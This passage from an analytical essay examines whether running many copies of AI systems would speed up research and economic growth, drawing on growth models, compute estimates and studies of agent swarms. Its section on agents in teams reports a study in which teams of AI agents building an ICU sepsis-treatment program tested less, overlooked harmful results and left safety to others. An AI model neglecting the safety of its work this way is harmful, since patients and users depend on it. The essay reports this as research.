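Population growth explains little of recent progress, though. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since the 1950s, and Jones attributes only about 0.3 points of that to population growth. The rest came from changes such as longer schooling, a larger share of people in research and less discrimination in hiring. Jones describes the calculation as back-of-the-envelope, but its main implication, that growth will eventually slow, is fairly robust because these other changes can't continue indefinitely. Nobody can spend a whole lifetime in school, and no more than 100 percent of people can be researchers. Once these changes end, only the 0.3 points from population growth will remain.

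According to Jones, research can't rely for long on better researchers instead of more of them. If each year of education makes someone 5 percent more productive, 20 years of it produces a better researcher, but the next generation has to start from nothing and, with the same education, ends up no better. This limit doesn't apply to AI in the same way, because a developer can build each model to be better than the last, and every copy has the improvement from the start.

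### Finding exceptional people

A larger population contains more exceptional people. How much this matters depends on how rare great ability is.

Suppose research ability follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with about two thirds of people within one standard deviation of the average. If Φ(x) is the share of people whose ability is below x, the chance that all N people in a group are below x is Φ(x)^N, which determines how good the best of them is likely to be. On average, the best of a thousand people is about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, the best of a million about 4.9 and the best of a billion about 6.1.

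Going from a million people to a billion raises the best person's ability by only 1.2 standard deviations, and it requires feeding, housing and educating a thousand times as many people. Even in a population of a billion, only about 480 people would be at least 4.9 standard deviations above average. A developer with an AI system at that level could exceed that number by starting 500 copies.

The calculation makes several strong assumptions. It assumes that the bell curve holds at the extremes, which is doubtful. If men's heights followed a bell curve with an average of 175 centimetres and a standard deviation of 7, the tallest of a billion men should be about 218 centimetres. Sultan Kösen, whose growth was due to a pituitary tumour, is 251 centimetres tall. Extreme research ability could also be more or less common than the curve implies. The calculation also treats ability as a single quantity,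 although a superb mathematician may be a poor experimenter.

The argument also assumes that someone finds and trains the best person, which often doesn't happen. Karnofsky's *One Cold Link* quotes Jones's figures that fewer than 10 million of the world's more than seven billion people work as full-time researchers or the equivalent, and that women made up less than 12 percent of American inventors as late as 2016. Much of the talent in a large population never goes into research, so countries could have many more good researchers without any more people.

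Exceptional people may also matter less than the argument implies. Newton and Leibniz both worked out calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, so losing any one of them might have delayed the discovery by only a few years. But someone still has to be good enough to make the discovery, and copying an AI system only removes the need to find that ability a second time.

### The Duplicator

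Karnofsky, in *The Duplicator*, combines the economists' ideas into an argument about copying. The machine in the title comes from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*. A person walks in and two identical people walk out, both adults with the same memories and skills. Each copy costs something to make, but there is no limit on how many people can make. The argument goes as follows:

1. People have ideas, and ideas increase how much each person can produce.
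2. Greater output can pay for more people.
3. More people have ideas at a faster rate, as long as their number grows faster than ideas get harder to find.
4. These steps form a loop, so growth accelerates for as long as the loop is intact.
5. The loop broke when richer people stopped having more children. Extra output then made people richer without making them more numerous, and growth became steady.
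6. The Duplicator would repair it, because output could buy more people again, and without the years it takes to raise them.

Karnofsky concludes that the economy, which now doubles every few decades, could double every year or even every month until it reached physical limits such as available energy.

Growth accelerates in a simple example where 100 people produce 100 units of goods and making one new copy of a person takes 10 units. In the first year, the population grows by 10 percent, to 110. People's ideas also raise productivity by 5 percent, so the next year each person produces 1.05 units, or 115.5 in total. That is enough for between 11 and 12 more copies, so the population grows by 10.5 percent. The growth rate keeps rising as people become more productive, because each person produces enough for a larger fraction of a copy.

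The argument requires people to spend the extra output on copies rather than on themselves. Parents in rich countries spent their extra income on themselves instead of having more children. But a child costs its parents money, whereas a copied worker can earn back its cost for whoever paid for it, so somebody has a reason to make copies as long as they earn more than they cost.

### Does history show accelerating growth?

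Karnofsky cites the past as evidence that such a loop can operate. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues projected the same historical trend and calculated that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Their choice of a Friday the 13th shows that they were joking, as Open Philanthropy notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. The trend began to fail within a few years of their paper because births fell.

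A more serious dispute is whether growth ever accelerated smoothly, which the researcher Ben Garfinkel questions in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. In the rival account, growth jumped a few times, most clearly with farming and again with industry, and changed little in between. If that is right, each jump had its own causes, and a larger population may not have been the main one.

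A commenter on Garfinkel's essay replies that critics are testing too strict a version of the idea. In Kremer's simple model, doubling the size of the economy doubles its growth rate. The commenter estimates that since 10,000 BC the growth rate has risen with about the 0.55 power of the size of the world economy. A doubling would then raise the growth rate by 46 percent, which is less than in Kremer's model but still means that growth accelerates. Karnofsky replies in *A note on historical economic growth* that the data are a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

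"Ambiguous" seems a fair description of this evidence. In Kremer's own figures, population grew by about 0.12 percent a year in the last thousand years BC but by only about 0.04 percent a year in the next thousand, although the population was much larger by then. The results of Kremer's statistical tests for a sudden break at the industrial revolution also depend on which years are included. A smooth curve through such data proves little. However, the Duplicator argument requires only that each step of the loop hold, and the evidence for some of the steps is much better than the evidence for the curve.

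*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years and found that the number of patents per unit of research spending had risen. Firms' average growth, excluding the effect of their patents, had fallen. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* argues that markets have become worse at turning inventions into productivity. On this view, extra researchers would produce plenty of inventions, but the economy would be slow to use them. However, patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, because firms can patent smaller advances than they used to. The argument also applies less to AI research, since a developer can use a better training method without waiting for a market to adopt it.

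The difficulty of finding ideas slows the loop but does not stop it. In the example of the hundred people, a larger β means technology grows more slowly for a given growth in population, but it still improves, so each person can pay for more copies than before. A resource that nobody can increase is a bigger threat to the loop.

Kremer's general model includes such a resource, land. With λ = 1, population growth in that model is proportional to population raised to the power 1 − βs, where s is the share of income that goes to land. If that share is one third and β is 1, the power is two thirds, and growth accelerates. If β is 3, close to the modern American estimate, the power is zero, and growth is steady. If land receives only a tenth of income, the power is 0.7 even with β at 3, and growth accelerates. Whether copying leads to explosive growth therefore depends on how much production relies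 on things that copying can't supply. AI copies need little land, but each needs chips and electricity.

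## How many copies can be run at once?

In Kremer's model, land limited how many people could be alive at one time. Chips similarly limit how many copies of an AI system can run at once. Published estimates for a single company range from about a hundred thousand to hundreds of millions, partly because they measure different things.

### The basic calculation

To produce a token, a model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter it uses. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and engineers call these the active parameters. A model with 200 billion active parameters therefore needs about 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Multiplying this by the number of tokens a copy produces each second gives the computing power that the copy takes up, so

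copies = usable inference compute ÷ (compute per token × tokens per second per copy).

Only part of a chip's power is usable, because chips spend much of their time waiting for numbers to arrive from memory.

Suppose a company's chips for running models can perform 10²¹ operations per second, and it gets useful work out of 10 percent of that, or 10²⁰. At 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, a copy that writes 50 tokens a second uses 4 × 10¹¹ × 50 = 2 × 10¹³ operations per second. The company can therefore run 10²⁰ ÷ (2 × 10¹³) = 5 million copies at once.

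The numbers are round but realistic. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated in late 2025 that OpenAI was running its models on the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. Assuming that 5 to 30 percent of that power was usable, it put the total at about 10²⁵ operations a day, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ a second.

The count changes in proportion to each assumption:

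| Change to the example | Copies |
|---|---|
| No change | 5 million |
| Ten times as many active parameters | 500,000 |
| A tenth as many active parameters | 50 million |
| 8 tokens per second, about as fast as a person thinks in words | 31 million |
| 500 tokens per second | 500,000 |
| 30 percent of the power usable | 15 million |

The figure for 500 tokens per second is probably too high, because running copies that fast requires putting fewer sessions on each chip, which wastes some of the chip's computing power.

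Memory sets a second limit, which matters most when the working texts are long. The Kimi model described earlier stores about 280 megabytes of intermediate results for an 8,000-token session. If a rack of chips has 10 terabytes free after loading the weights, it can hold about 36,000 such sessions. If the stored results grow in proportion to the text, a million-token session needs 35 gigabytes, and fewer than 300 will fit. The chips must also reread those results for every new token, which slows them down. Engineers have found ways to compress the results, but a copy that has spent weeks on a research project will still take up far more memory than one that answers a short question.

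### The chips that trained the model

A company that has just finished training a model already owns or rents enough hardware to run many copies of it. AI researchers call this a compute overhang.

The size of the overhang follows from how training works. For each token of training text, the computer performs about six operations per active parameter. That is three times as many as it needs to run the model, because it also has to work out how to change each weight. Chips that get through D tokens in T seconds of training can therefore produce about 3D/T tokens a second afterwards, if they work equally efficiently. If each copy writes *s* tokens a second,

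copies = 3D ÷ (T × *s*).

The formula no longer includes the model's size because a larger model takes both more computing power to run and more chips to train in the same time.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. The same chips can then produce about 10 million tokens a second, enough to run 800,000 copies that each write ten words a second. Chips are usually less efficient at running a model than at training one, so the real number of copies might be a few times smaller.

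Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a similar figure. They estimated that the chips needed to train a leading model in early 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. According to the formula, one way this could happen is for developers to train on more text in the same amount of time.

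The company could therefore start with several hundred thousand copies of the first AI system able to do some research job. It may already have run that many during training, because in the later stages the model makes many attempts at each problem and learns from the ones that succeed.

The overhang lasts only as long as the chips are free to run copies. If a company starts training its next model straight away, it needs the chips for that.

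### More copies on the same chips

Better software also increases the number of copies that can run at once. If engineers can get the same ability from a smaller model, or from fewer tokens, each copy needs less hardware. Eth and Davidson estimate that this kind of efficiency doubles about every six months. At that rate, the company in the example could run 20 million copies after a year and 80 million after two, without buying more chips.

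The six-month estimate comes from taking a rough midpoint between two measurements. The computing power needed to train a language model to a given level had halved about every eight months, while the price of running one had halved about every 3.6 months. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits, so the price trend overstates the gains from software.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) relies more on prices. OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5 in late 2022. Less than three years later, a model that scored better on a broad test of knowledge cost about $0.04, a 500-fold drop, which the paper treats as roughly tenfold a year. The computing power available to run models was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives 25 times as many copies each year at a fixed level of ability, while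 the number of human researchers grows by at most 4 percent.

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine starting with 100,000 AI researchers as good as human experts. If their number grew 25-fold a year, they would outnumber the world's roughly ten million human researchers after about 17 months. In the paper's conservative scenario, with fivefold growth a year, this would take just under three years.

The tenfold figure for efficiency may be too high. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on standard tests than on other work. A calculation in MacAskill and Moorhouse's footnotes also implies a smaller gain, because in it, quadrupling effective training compute only halves the compute needed to run a model. They estimate that effective training compute grows tenfold a year, which would cut the compute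 needed to run a model to about a third. The number of copies would then grow about eightfold a year, still far faster than the number of people.

All of these rates are for a fixed level of ability. Companies usually use much of the gain for better models rather than more copies, so the number of copies of the *best* model may grow far more slowly.

### What the published counts measure

Epoch AI wanted to know how many people's work OpenAI's chips could do, rather than how many sessions they could run. Its formula is

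digital workers = tokens produced per day ÷ tokens needed for one person's day of work.

It estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. The company in the example above would produce about 22 trillion.

The number of tokens in a day's work is much less certain. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so the 19 trillion tokens would equal the work of about 80 million people. But a model may need more tokens than a person to do the same job. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on tasks it has timed people doing, found that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, the estimate falls to between 2.4 million and 24 million digital workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and got a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90 percent interval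 from 400,000 to around 300 million.

Some earlier estimates divided a company's computing power by that of a human brain. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, OpenAI's chips match only about 100,000 brains, roughly a sixtieth of Epoch AI's median (the article gives a five-hundredth). The brain figure is a guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and a model doesn't have to use as much computing power as a brain to do a particular task. The count based on tokens is better for work that models can already do.

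Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimates that an H100 takes about half an hour to do an hour of expert work. All the world's AI chips at the end of 2024, equivalent to about 4 million H100s, could therefore do at most 8 million hours of work per hour. Because chips run all day and people work about eight hours, this is equivalent to at most 24 million people, or six per chip. Epoch AI's median comes to about 15 per chip, so the two estimates differ by a factor of only about 2.5, which is small compared with the uncertainty in either.

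Forecasts of future AI systems often assume that copies will also think much faster than people. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company will run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. Together, they would do as much thinking as 50 million copies at human speed.

Forethought has also described how the numbers might change in a software intelligence explosion, meaning AI progress that keeps accelerating through better software alone. The example starts with 30,000 AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, and ends with 30 million at 120 times human speed. That is equivalent to going from 900,000 researchers at human speed to 3.6 billion, a 4,000-fold increase. The software improvements behind this increase are equivalent to a million-fold increase in computing power, and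 much of that gain goes into making each copy more capable. Forethought set the starting number by definition rather than by counting chips. It stipulated that 30 AI systems running at 30 times human speed would replace each human researcher at a company, so 30,000 systems correspond to a staff of 1,000.

### Systems that think for longer

These counts would be much too high for a system that needs far more computing power per task. The philosopher Toby Ord expects that the first systems to match people may need this much. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he explains that developers had begun to improve their models by letting them reason at length before answering. OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much computing power as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

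If a new system needs 100 times as much computing power per task, the same chips can handle only 1 percent as many tasks at once. The 5 million copies in the example would do the work of 50,000. With a factor of 10,000, they would do the work of 500. Eth and Davidson accept that an early system might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of a human expert's thought, in which case 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

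Ord adds that such a system might at first cost more than the people it could replace. In that case, its developer couldn't use profits from it to rent chips for more copies. Safety researchers and governments might then get a chance to study human-level AI before it was common. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* likewise predicts that if developers rely on this kind of reasoning, the first human-level system will be more expensive and fewer copies of it will run.

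The high cost may not last. Epoch AI replied to Ord in February 2026 that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, or about fivefold a year.

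At those rates, a system that starts out 100 times too expensive would reach the original cost in two to three years. Ord's argument therefore supports a delay rather than a lasting shortage of copies. That is still a long delay in a field where rivals catch up with one another in months.

### The cost of an hour's work

Ord returned to the subject in December 2025 with *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, which used a chart from METR to compare the hourly cost of AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, with that of software engineers at $120 an hour. For a given budget, he took the longest tasks an agent could complete with a 50% success rate and divided the budget by the hours a person would need for them.

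At their cheapest, the agents cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3). They cost much more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour. Models that could do longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour, so Ord concluded that the most impressive results might be too expensive to use in practice. He warned that the prices for the OpenAI models were estimates and might be several times too high.

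A later analysis of METR's records, linked in the comments on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, reached the opposite conclusion. Successful runs near the limit of the leading models' abilities cost about 3 percent as much as a person, and this share had not risen as models improved. Ord's budgets had to be large enough for the most expensive tasks an agent completed, but he divided them by the length of shorter tasks. GPT-5's median cost for a completed task of one to two hours was $1.29.

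The reply is convincing about the trend, but the 3 percent figure is harder to apply to real work, because it leaves out failed runs, and models tend to succeed on the cheaper tasks. Someone also has to find out which runs failed, and much of research lacks the clear success criteria that METR's tasks have.

METR (2026) made a more direct comparison in July, using a small piece of real AI research. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and by March 2026 the record was under 90 seconds. METR interviewed two regular contributors and estimated that each further 1 percent improvement takes a skilled person about 16 hours, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then spent more than $10,000 on AI agents that tried to beat the record on their own.

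GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when METR retested them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, and were better value than people up to a budget of at most about $3,000, the price of 20 hours of skilled work. Beyond that, people achieved more for the same money. The human side of the comparison is very rough, and both companies have since released stronger models. But the result shows why a single hourly rate can mislead, since these agents were cheap for the first few improvements and poor value after that. Most of the money went on experiments rather than on running the agents. METR thinks its setup was wasteful, but that a better one wouldn't much change the budget at which people become better value.

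### Paying customers use the same chips

The chips in Epoch AI's count of 7 million digital workers were already in use. They made up about 44 percent of OpenAI's total, and ChatGPT alone was handling around 4 billion messages a day. OpenAI would have had to turn its customers away to put all of those workers on research.

A company short of chips gives up revenue from customers when it runs a copy of its model in-house. If an hour of the model's work costs $5 in computing power and customers would pay $20 for it, each hour of in-house use costs the company $20. This cost will rise as models learn to do more valuable work and customers become willing to pay more.

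A leading company can also try to rent chips that others are using now. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the world's AI computing power at about 20 million H100 equivalents and estimates that OpenAI was using somewhat over a tenth of it at the end of 2025. Likely users of the rest include smaller developers, firms that run open-weight models, and AI systems for images, biology, robotics and recommendations. Even if OpenAI outbid all of them, it would have less than ten times as much computing power, and it would have to wait for new chips to get more.

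The number of copies available for research depends on the share of its chips a company gives them. AI 2027 forecasts that its million fast copies will use only 6 percent of their company's computing power, with a much larger share going to experiments. If the company in the example gave 6 percent of its inference compute to research, its copies would produce about 1.3 trillion tokens a day. At the rate GPT-5 used tokens on METR's tasks, that equals the work of between 160,000 and 1.6 million people. If the first system that can do the research needs 100 times as many tokens, that many tokens would equal the work of between 1,600 and 16,000 people. Epoch AI estimated that all the leading AI companies together had about 10,000 employees, not all of them researchers.

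## Do a thousand copies do a thousand times the research?

On the estimates above, a company that gave research only 6 percent of the chips it uses to run models might get as much thinking from those chips as from 160,000 to 1.6 million people. How much research this would produce depends on how much of the work is new. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares research with manufacturing. A company can always make twice as many goods by running a second factory identical to the first. If it runs a second identical laboratory, both laboratories may make the same discovery, and the second discovery is worth almost nothing because everybody could already use the first.

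Copies of an AI system are especially likely to repeat each other's work, because a thousand copies with the same weights and instructions will tend to begin with the same few ideas. Their operator can give each copy a different task, but then someone has to come up with a thousand tasks worth doing.

### The duplication penalty in numbers

The growth equation accounts for this loss with λ, the duplication penalty. If the number of equally able researchers, human or AI, rises N-fold, the pace of progress rises by a factor of N^λ:

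| λ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 126 | 16,000 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 8 | 63 |

Even at λ = 0.3, a thousandfold increase would at first compress ten years of progress into 15 months. But λ matters a great deal for an increase this large, and it is hard to estimate from past growth. The steady growth rate, λg_R/β, depends on λ and β only through their ratio. If the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year and technology by 2 percent, then λ = 1 with β = 2 fits the data, and so does λ = 0.5 with β = 1.

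Suppose the number of researchers increases a thousandfold once, then keeps growing at 4 percent a year. With either pair of values, technology eventually becomes about 32 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. But it reaches ten times its starting level in under two and a half years with the first pair and about twelve and a half years with the second, compared with 115 years without the increase. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, which did little harm for their purposes but would matter a great deal in a forecast of what copying will do.

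AI agents make λ easier to measure, because an experimenter can give the same task to one agent and then to many. Toby Ord's *Swarm Scaling* analysed such results for "swarms", which are large groups of agents working together on one task. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, Ord found that ten times as many agents are worth about as much as letting a single agent write three to five times as many tokens, which puts λ between roughly 0.5 and 0.7. For example, a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to perform equally well. Each of the four wrote half as many tokens as the single agent, so the swarm could in theory finish in half the time.

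At λ = 0.5, a thousand agents would finish about 32 times faster than one agent and use about 32 times as many tokens. Ord had hoped to find a lower λ, since that would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

These figures come from agents sharing a single task, whereas the λ in the growth equation describes a whole field. A field contains many separate problems, so researchers may get in each other's way less, and λ could be higher. It could also be lower if the copies all choose the same promising problems. Extrapolating from four agents to a million adds further uncertainty.

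### Can a field use any number of researchers?

Trammell doubts that any fixed λ can be right for very large numbers. At λ = 0.5, about 2.8 billion researchers could do a year's work in ten minutes, which is absurd for most kinds of research. In Trammell's example, no number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a factory that makes robots in the next ten minutes. They would first have to think of an improvement, build it and test it, probably several times.

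Trammell therefore adds a second quantity to the usual models, parallelization technology, which means the tools and methods that let many researchers work usefully at the same time. Whichever is scarcer sets the pace:

effective research = the smaller of R and P

where R is the research effort available and P is the most that current tools and methods can put to use. Suppose a laboratory can keep 10,000 researchers usefully busy. If it has 1,000, then hiring more will help. If it has a million copies of an AI system, 990,000 of them add nothing until its methods improve. (In reality the gains would probably tail off gradually rather than stop at a particular number.)

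P can rise. For example, a good enough simulator of the robot factory would let engineers test many changes at once, and better robots might let them rebuild the factory much faster. Trammell thinks P has usually risen fast enough that the supply of researchers was the tighter limit. That is plausible for human researchers, whose numbers grow by a few percent a year. But the number of copies could grow many times faster, which could make P the tighter limit. Standard models of AI progress, such as Forethought's, don't include a limit of this kind.

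### Steps that have to wait for other steps

Amdahl's law, described earlier, applies to research too, because some steps can't start until others have finished. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates this with networks of steps, in which an agent can begin a step only after all the steps it builds on are complete. If a project contains 1,000 hours of work and its longest chain of dependent steps takes 50 hours, the project will take at least 50 hours. Twenty agents might finish in that time if they divided the work perfectly, and a thousand agents couldn't finish any sooner.

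Training runs are chains of this sort, because each adjustment to the weights starts from the result of the previous one. With more chips, a company can run more experiments side by side, but it needs faster chips or a better method to finish a given experiment sooner.

However many chips a company has, it can't avoid the wait by trying everything at once and keeping the best result. Trammell calculates that even if each weight were only a one or a zero, a model with 10 trillion weights would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions. Light would take vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross a structure big enough to store them all. Researchers therefore have to wait for the results of early experiments to decide which later ones are worth running.

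Nobody knows how long the chains in AI research are. In *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, the paper behind the essay, Trammell suggests looking at the history of the NanoGPT speedrun, the model-training contest described earlier. A large enough team could have found all the improvements at once if they work independently, but the contestants probably had to find them in order if most help only in combination with earlier ones.

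### Dividing up the work

The copies also need to plan work that doesn't overlap, learn from one another's results and combine what they produce. In some ways this should be easier for them than for people, since they start with the same training and can share their notes in full. Trammell expects the change from human to AI researchers to bring a large one-time increase in how many can work together, but there would still be a limit.

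One reason is the amount each copy would have to read. If each of a thousand copies sends a 1,000-token report to all the others, each copy receives about a million tokens, nearly as much as Kimi K3's context window can hold. With 10,000 copies, no copy could hold all the reports at once. The copies would need summaries, specialists and a way to decide who needs to know what, much as a large company does.

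Developers have made progress in getting agents to work together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes Claude Research, an Anthropic product in which a lead agent assigns parts of a question to other agents. In Anthropic's own tests, it did 90.2 percent better than a single agent running Claude Opus 4, and working in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90 percent. But the group used 3.75 times as many tokens as the single agent, so some of the gain came from doing more work, although a single agent might have struggled to use that many tokens well in one context window.

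Searching for information is also easy to divide, since one agent's search doesn't disturb another's, whereas agents that edit the same program can undo each other's changes. In 2025 Anthropic's engineers organised much of the work by hand, writing instructions that fixed the agents' roles and how many to start. Epoch AI expected developers to replace such instructions with training, so that models would learn when to call in others. A few months later, Moonshot trained a lead agent in Kimi K2.5 to start specialised helpers and run them in parallel. According to Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself*, Moonshot reported that this cut the waiting time by a factor of 4.5.

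Ethan Mollick, who teaches and studies management, had expected that people would need to design teams of agents carefully, as they design companies, and that working out how would take time. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) now thinks that AI can learn to organise work too. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, likewise expects better use of multiple agents to raise the point at which extra computing power stops helping on a task. If they are right, P will rise quickly, but it would have to rise very quickly to keep up with the number of copies.

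### Three ways it could go

Suppose AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of the software's efficiency doubles the number of copies. Trammell distinguishes three cases.

1. P grows at least as fast as effective research inputs. It then never holds the copies back, and the standard models are right.
2. P grows more slowly than the number of copies but still faster than the problems get harder. Progress keeps accelerating, though less sharply.
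3. P grows only fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty. Progress may be faster than it was with human researchers, but it settles at a steady rate.

In the growth equation, the boundary between the last two cases is steady growth, which requires the research a field can use to grow β/λ times as fast as its technology. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, that is half as fast, so each doubling of efficiency would have to raise P by 41 percent. Progress would accelerate if each doubling raised P by 60 percent, and gradually slow down if it raised P by 20 percent.

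Trammell concludes that an explosion of technology is still likely once AI can do research, but that nobody can forecast its timing from past growth alone. This seems right, so the argument can't yet support a prediction of delay either. Nobody has measured how fast P grows. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, to see when the extra agents start to duplicate work or get in each other's way. METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun came close to this but compared budgets rather than numbers of agents.

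### Agents in teams check less

A group of agents can also leave out work that each of them would have done alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gave the same programming jobs to one Claude agent and to teams of nine agents running the same model. In each team, a project manager divided the job into eight parts and gave each part to a different coder.

For one job, the agents used 400 patient records to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for a single agent's. The gap was around 35 points for Claude Opus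 4.6 and 4.7 and at most about 5 for two less capable models.

A second job was to build a program that recommends news articles without spreading misinformation. On this job, Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A better model therefore doesn't reliably make a better team, and a good result on one job is weak evidence of a good result on the next.

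Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the records of each run. In the sepsis job, teams tested the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, so they noticed harmful results less often. When they did notice them, they were less likely to try to fix them. Coders tended to treat anything outside their own part as someone else's responsibility. These differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap. The link was weaker in the news job, where it held consistently for only one of the five models.

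Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat sometimes helped. Teams did best when one coder was responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. With both measures in place, the teams usually did about as well as a single agent.

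The experiment shows that a copy that would have caught a problem while working alone may let it pass when it has an eighth of the job. It doesn't show that teams write worse programs in general, because the two goals conflicted, and a team that caught fewer sepsis cases also spent less money. In a research team, a faulty experiment might similarly go unnoticed because every agent assumes another has checked it. The managers of a thousand copies would have to assign some of them to check the combined work, which leaves fewer for new work.

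### A hundred Einsteins

Even perfectly organised copies might all miss the same thing. Trammell notes that copies of a model as clever as Einstein would still share Einstein's biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Bohr accepted and helped to develop the idea that chance plays a basic part in nature, an idea Einstein disliked.

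Shared blind spots can cancel most of the benefit of repeated attempts. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of solving each hard problem every time it tries. If the attempts are independent, at least one of a thousand copies will almost certainly succeed. Now suppose the 1 percent is an average across problems. Each copy has a 2 percent chance on half of the problems and no chance on the other half, because those require an idea the model never considers. The thousand copies will solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second. A test of a single copy would give the same average score in both situations.

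Something similar happens when copies pool their judgement, for example about which experiment looks most promising. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* copies is only as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With ρ = 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent judges, and no number of copies is worth more than that.

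The errors of today's models appear to be substantially correlated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so a laboratory can't fully solve the problem by mixing models from several suppliers.

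Open-ended questions produce similar answers too. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers were variations on "time is a river", and most of the rest described time as a weaver. The models picked their words partly at random, but this varied the wording much more than the idea. However, writing a metaphor is very different from planning research, and neither study measured how much this similarity slows research down.

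Trammell calls the present lack of variety a severe limitation but expects it to be temporary. Developers can train copies of a model differently or let them learn from different experience, whereas people can't rewire their brains at will. A team of AI systems could eventually be more varied than a human team of the same size.

This kind of variety would remove some of the advantages of copying. Copies with different weights can't share one reading of the weights from memory, so each costs more to run. The averaging experiments described earlier suggest that they are also harder to merge. Operators can get some variety without these drawbacks by telling identical copies to take different approaches, though this works only for approaches that a person or the model can think of.

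### Faster work or harder problems?

The futurist Ramez Naam also argues, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), that more agents can get through many problems sooner but add much less to the difficulty of the problems a system can solve. He compares the gains measured in experiments with up to 100 agents to the gains assumed in models of an intelligence explosion. The measured gains are far smaller, and often shrink quickly or may even stop. When he extrapolates both to a billion agents, the gap grows to several orders of magnitude.

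This can be true even though Ord found a fairly high λ, because a single agent also gets diminishing returns from working longer. Suppose an agent's score on a set of hard problems rises by 10 points each time it writes ten times as many tokens. At λ = 0.5, ten agents do as well as one agent writing about three times as many tokens, which adds 5 points. A hundred agents add 10 points, and a billion add 45, only nine times the gain from ten. If the score itself rose with the square root of the number of agents, the gain from a billion would be about 15,000 times the gain from ten.

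Which of these matters for AI progress depends on what research needs. If one copy could solve most research problems given enough time, speed matters most, and Ord's λ is the better guide. If progress depends on a few ideas that no copy is likely to have, Naam's pessimism is more appropriate. He regards conceptual breakthroughs as the harder question and accepts that there is less experimental data than he would like.

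Naam also cites OpenAI figures in which token use per researcher grew 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose by only 60 percent. This is weaker evidence about agents working in parallel, because researchers use tokens for much besides planning experiments, and each experiment needs its own computing power, which extra agents don't provide.

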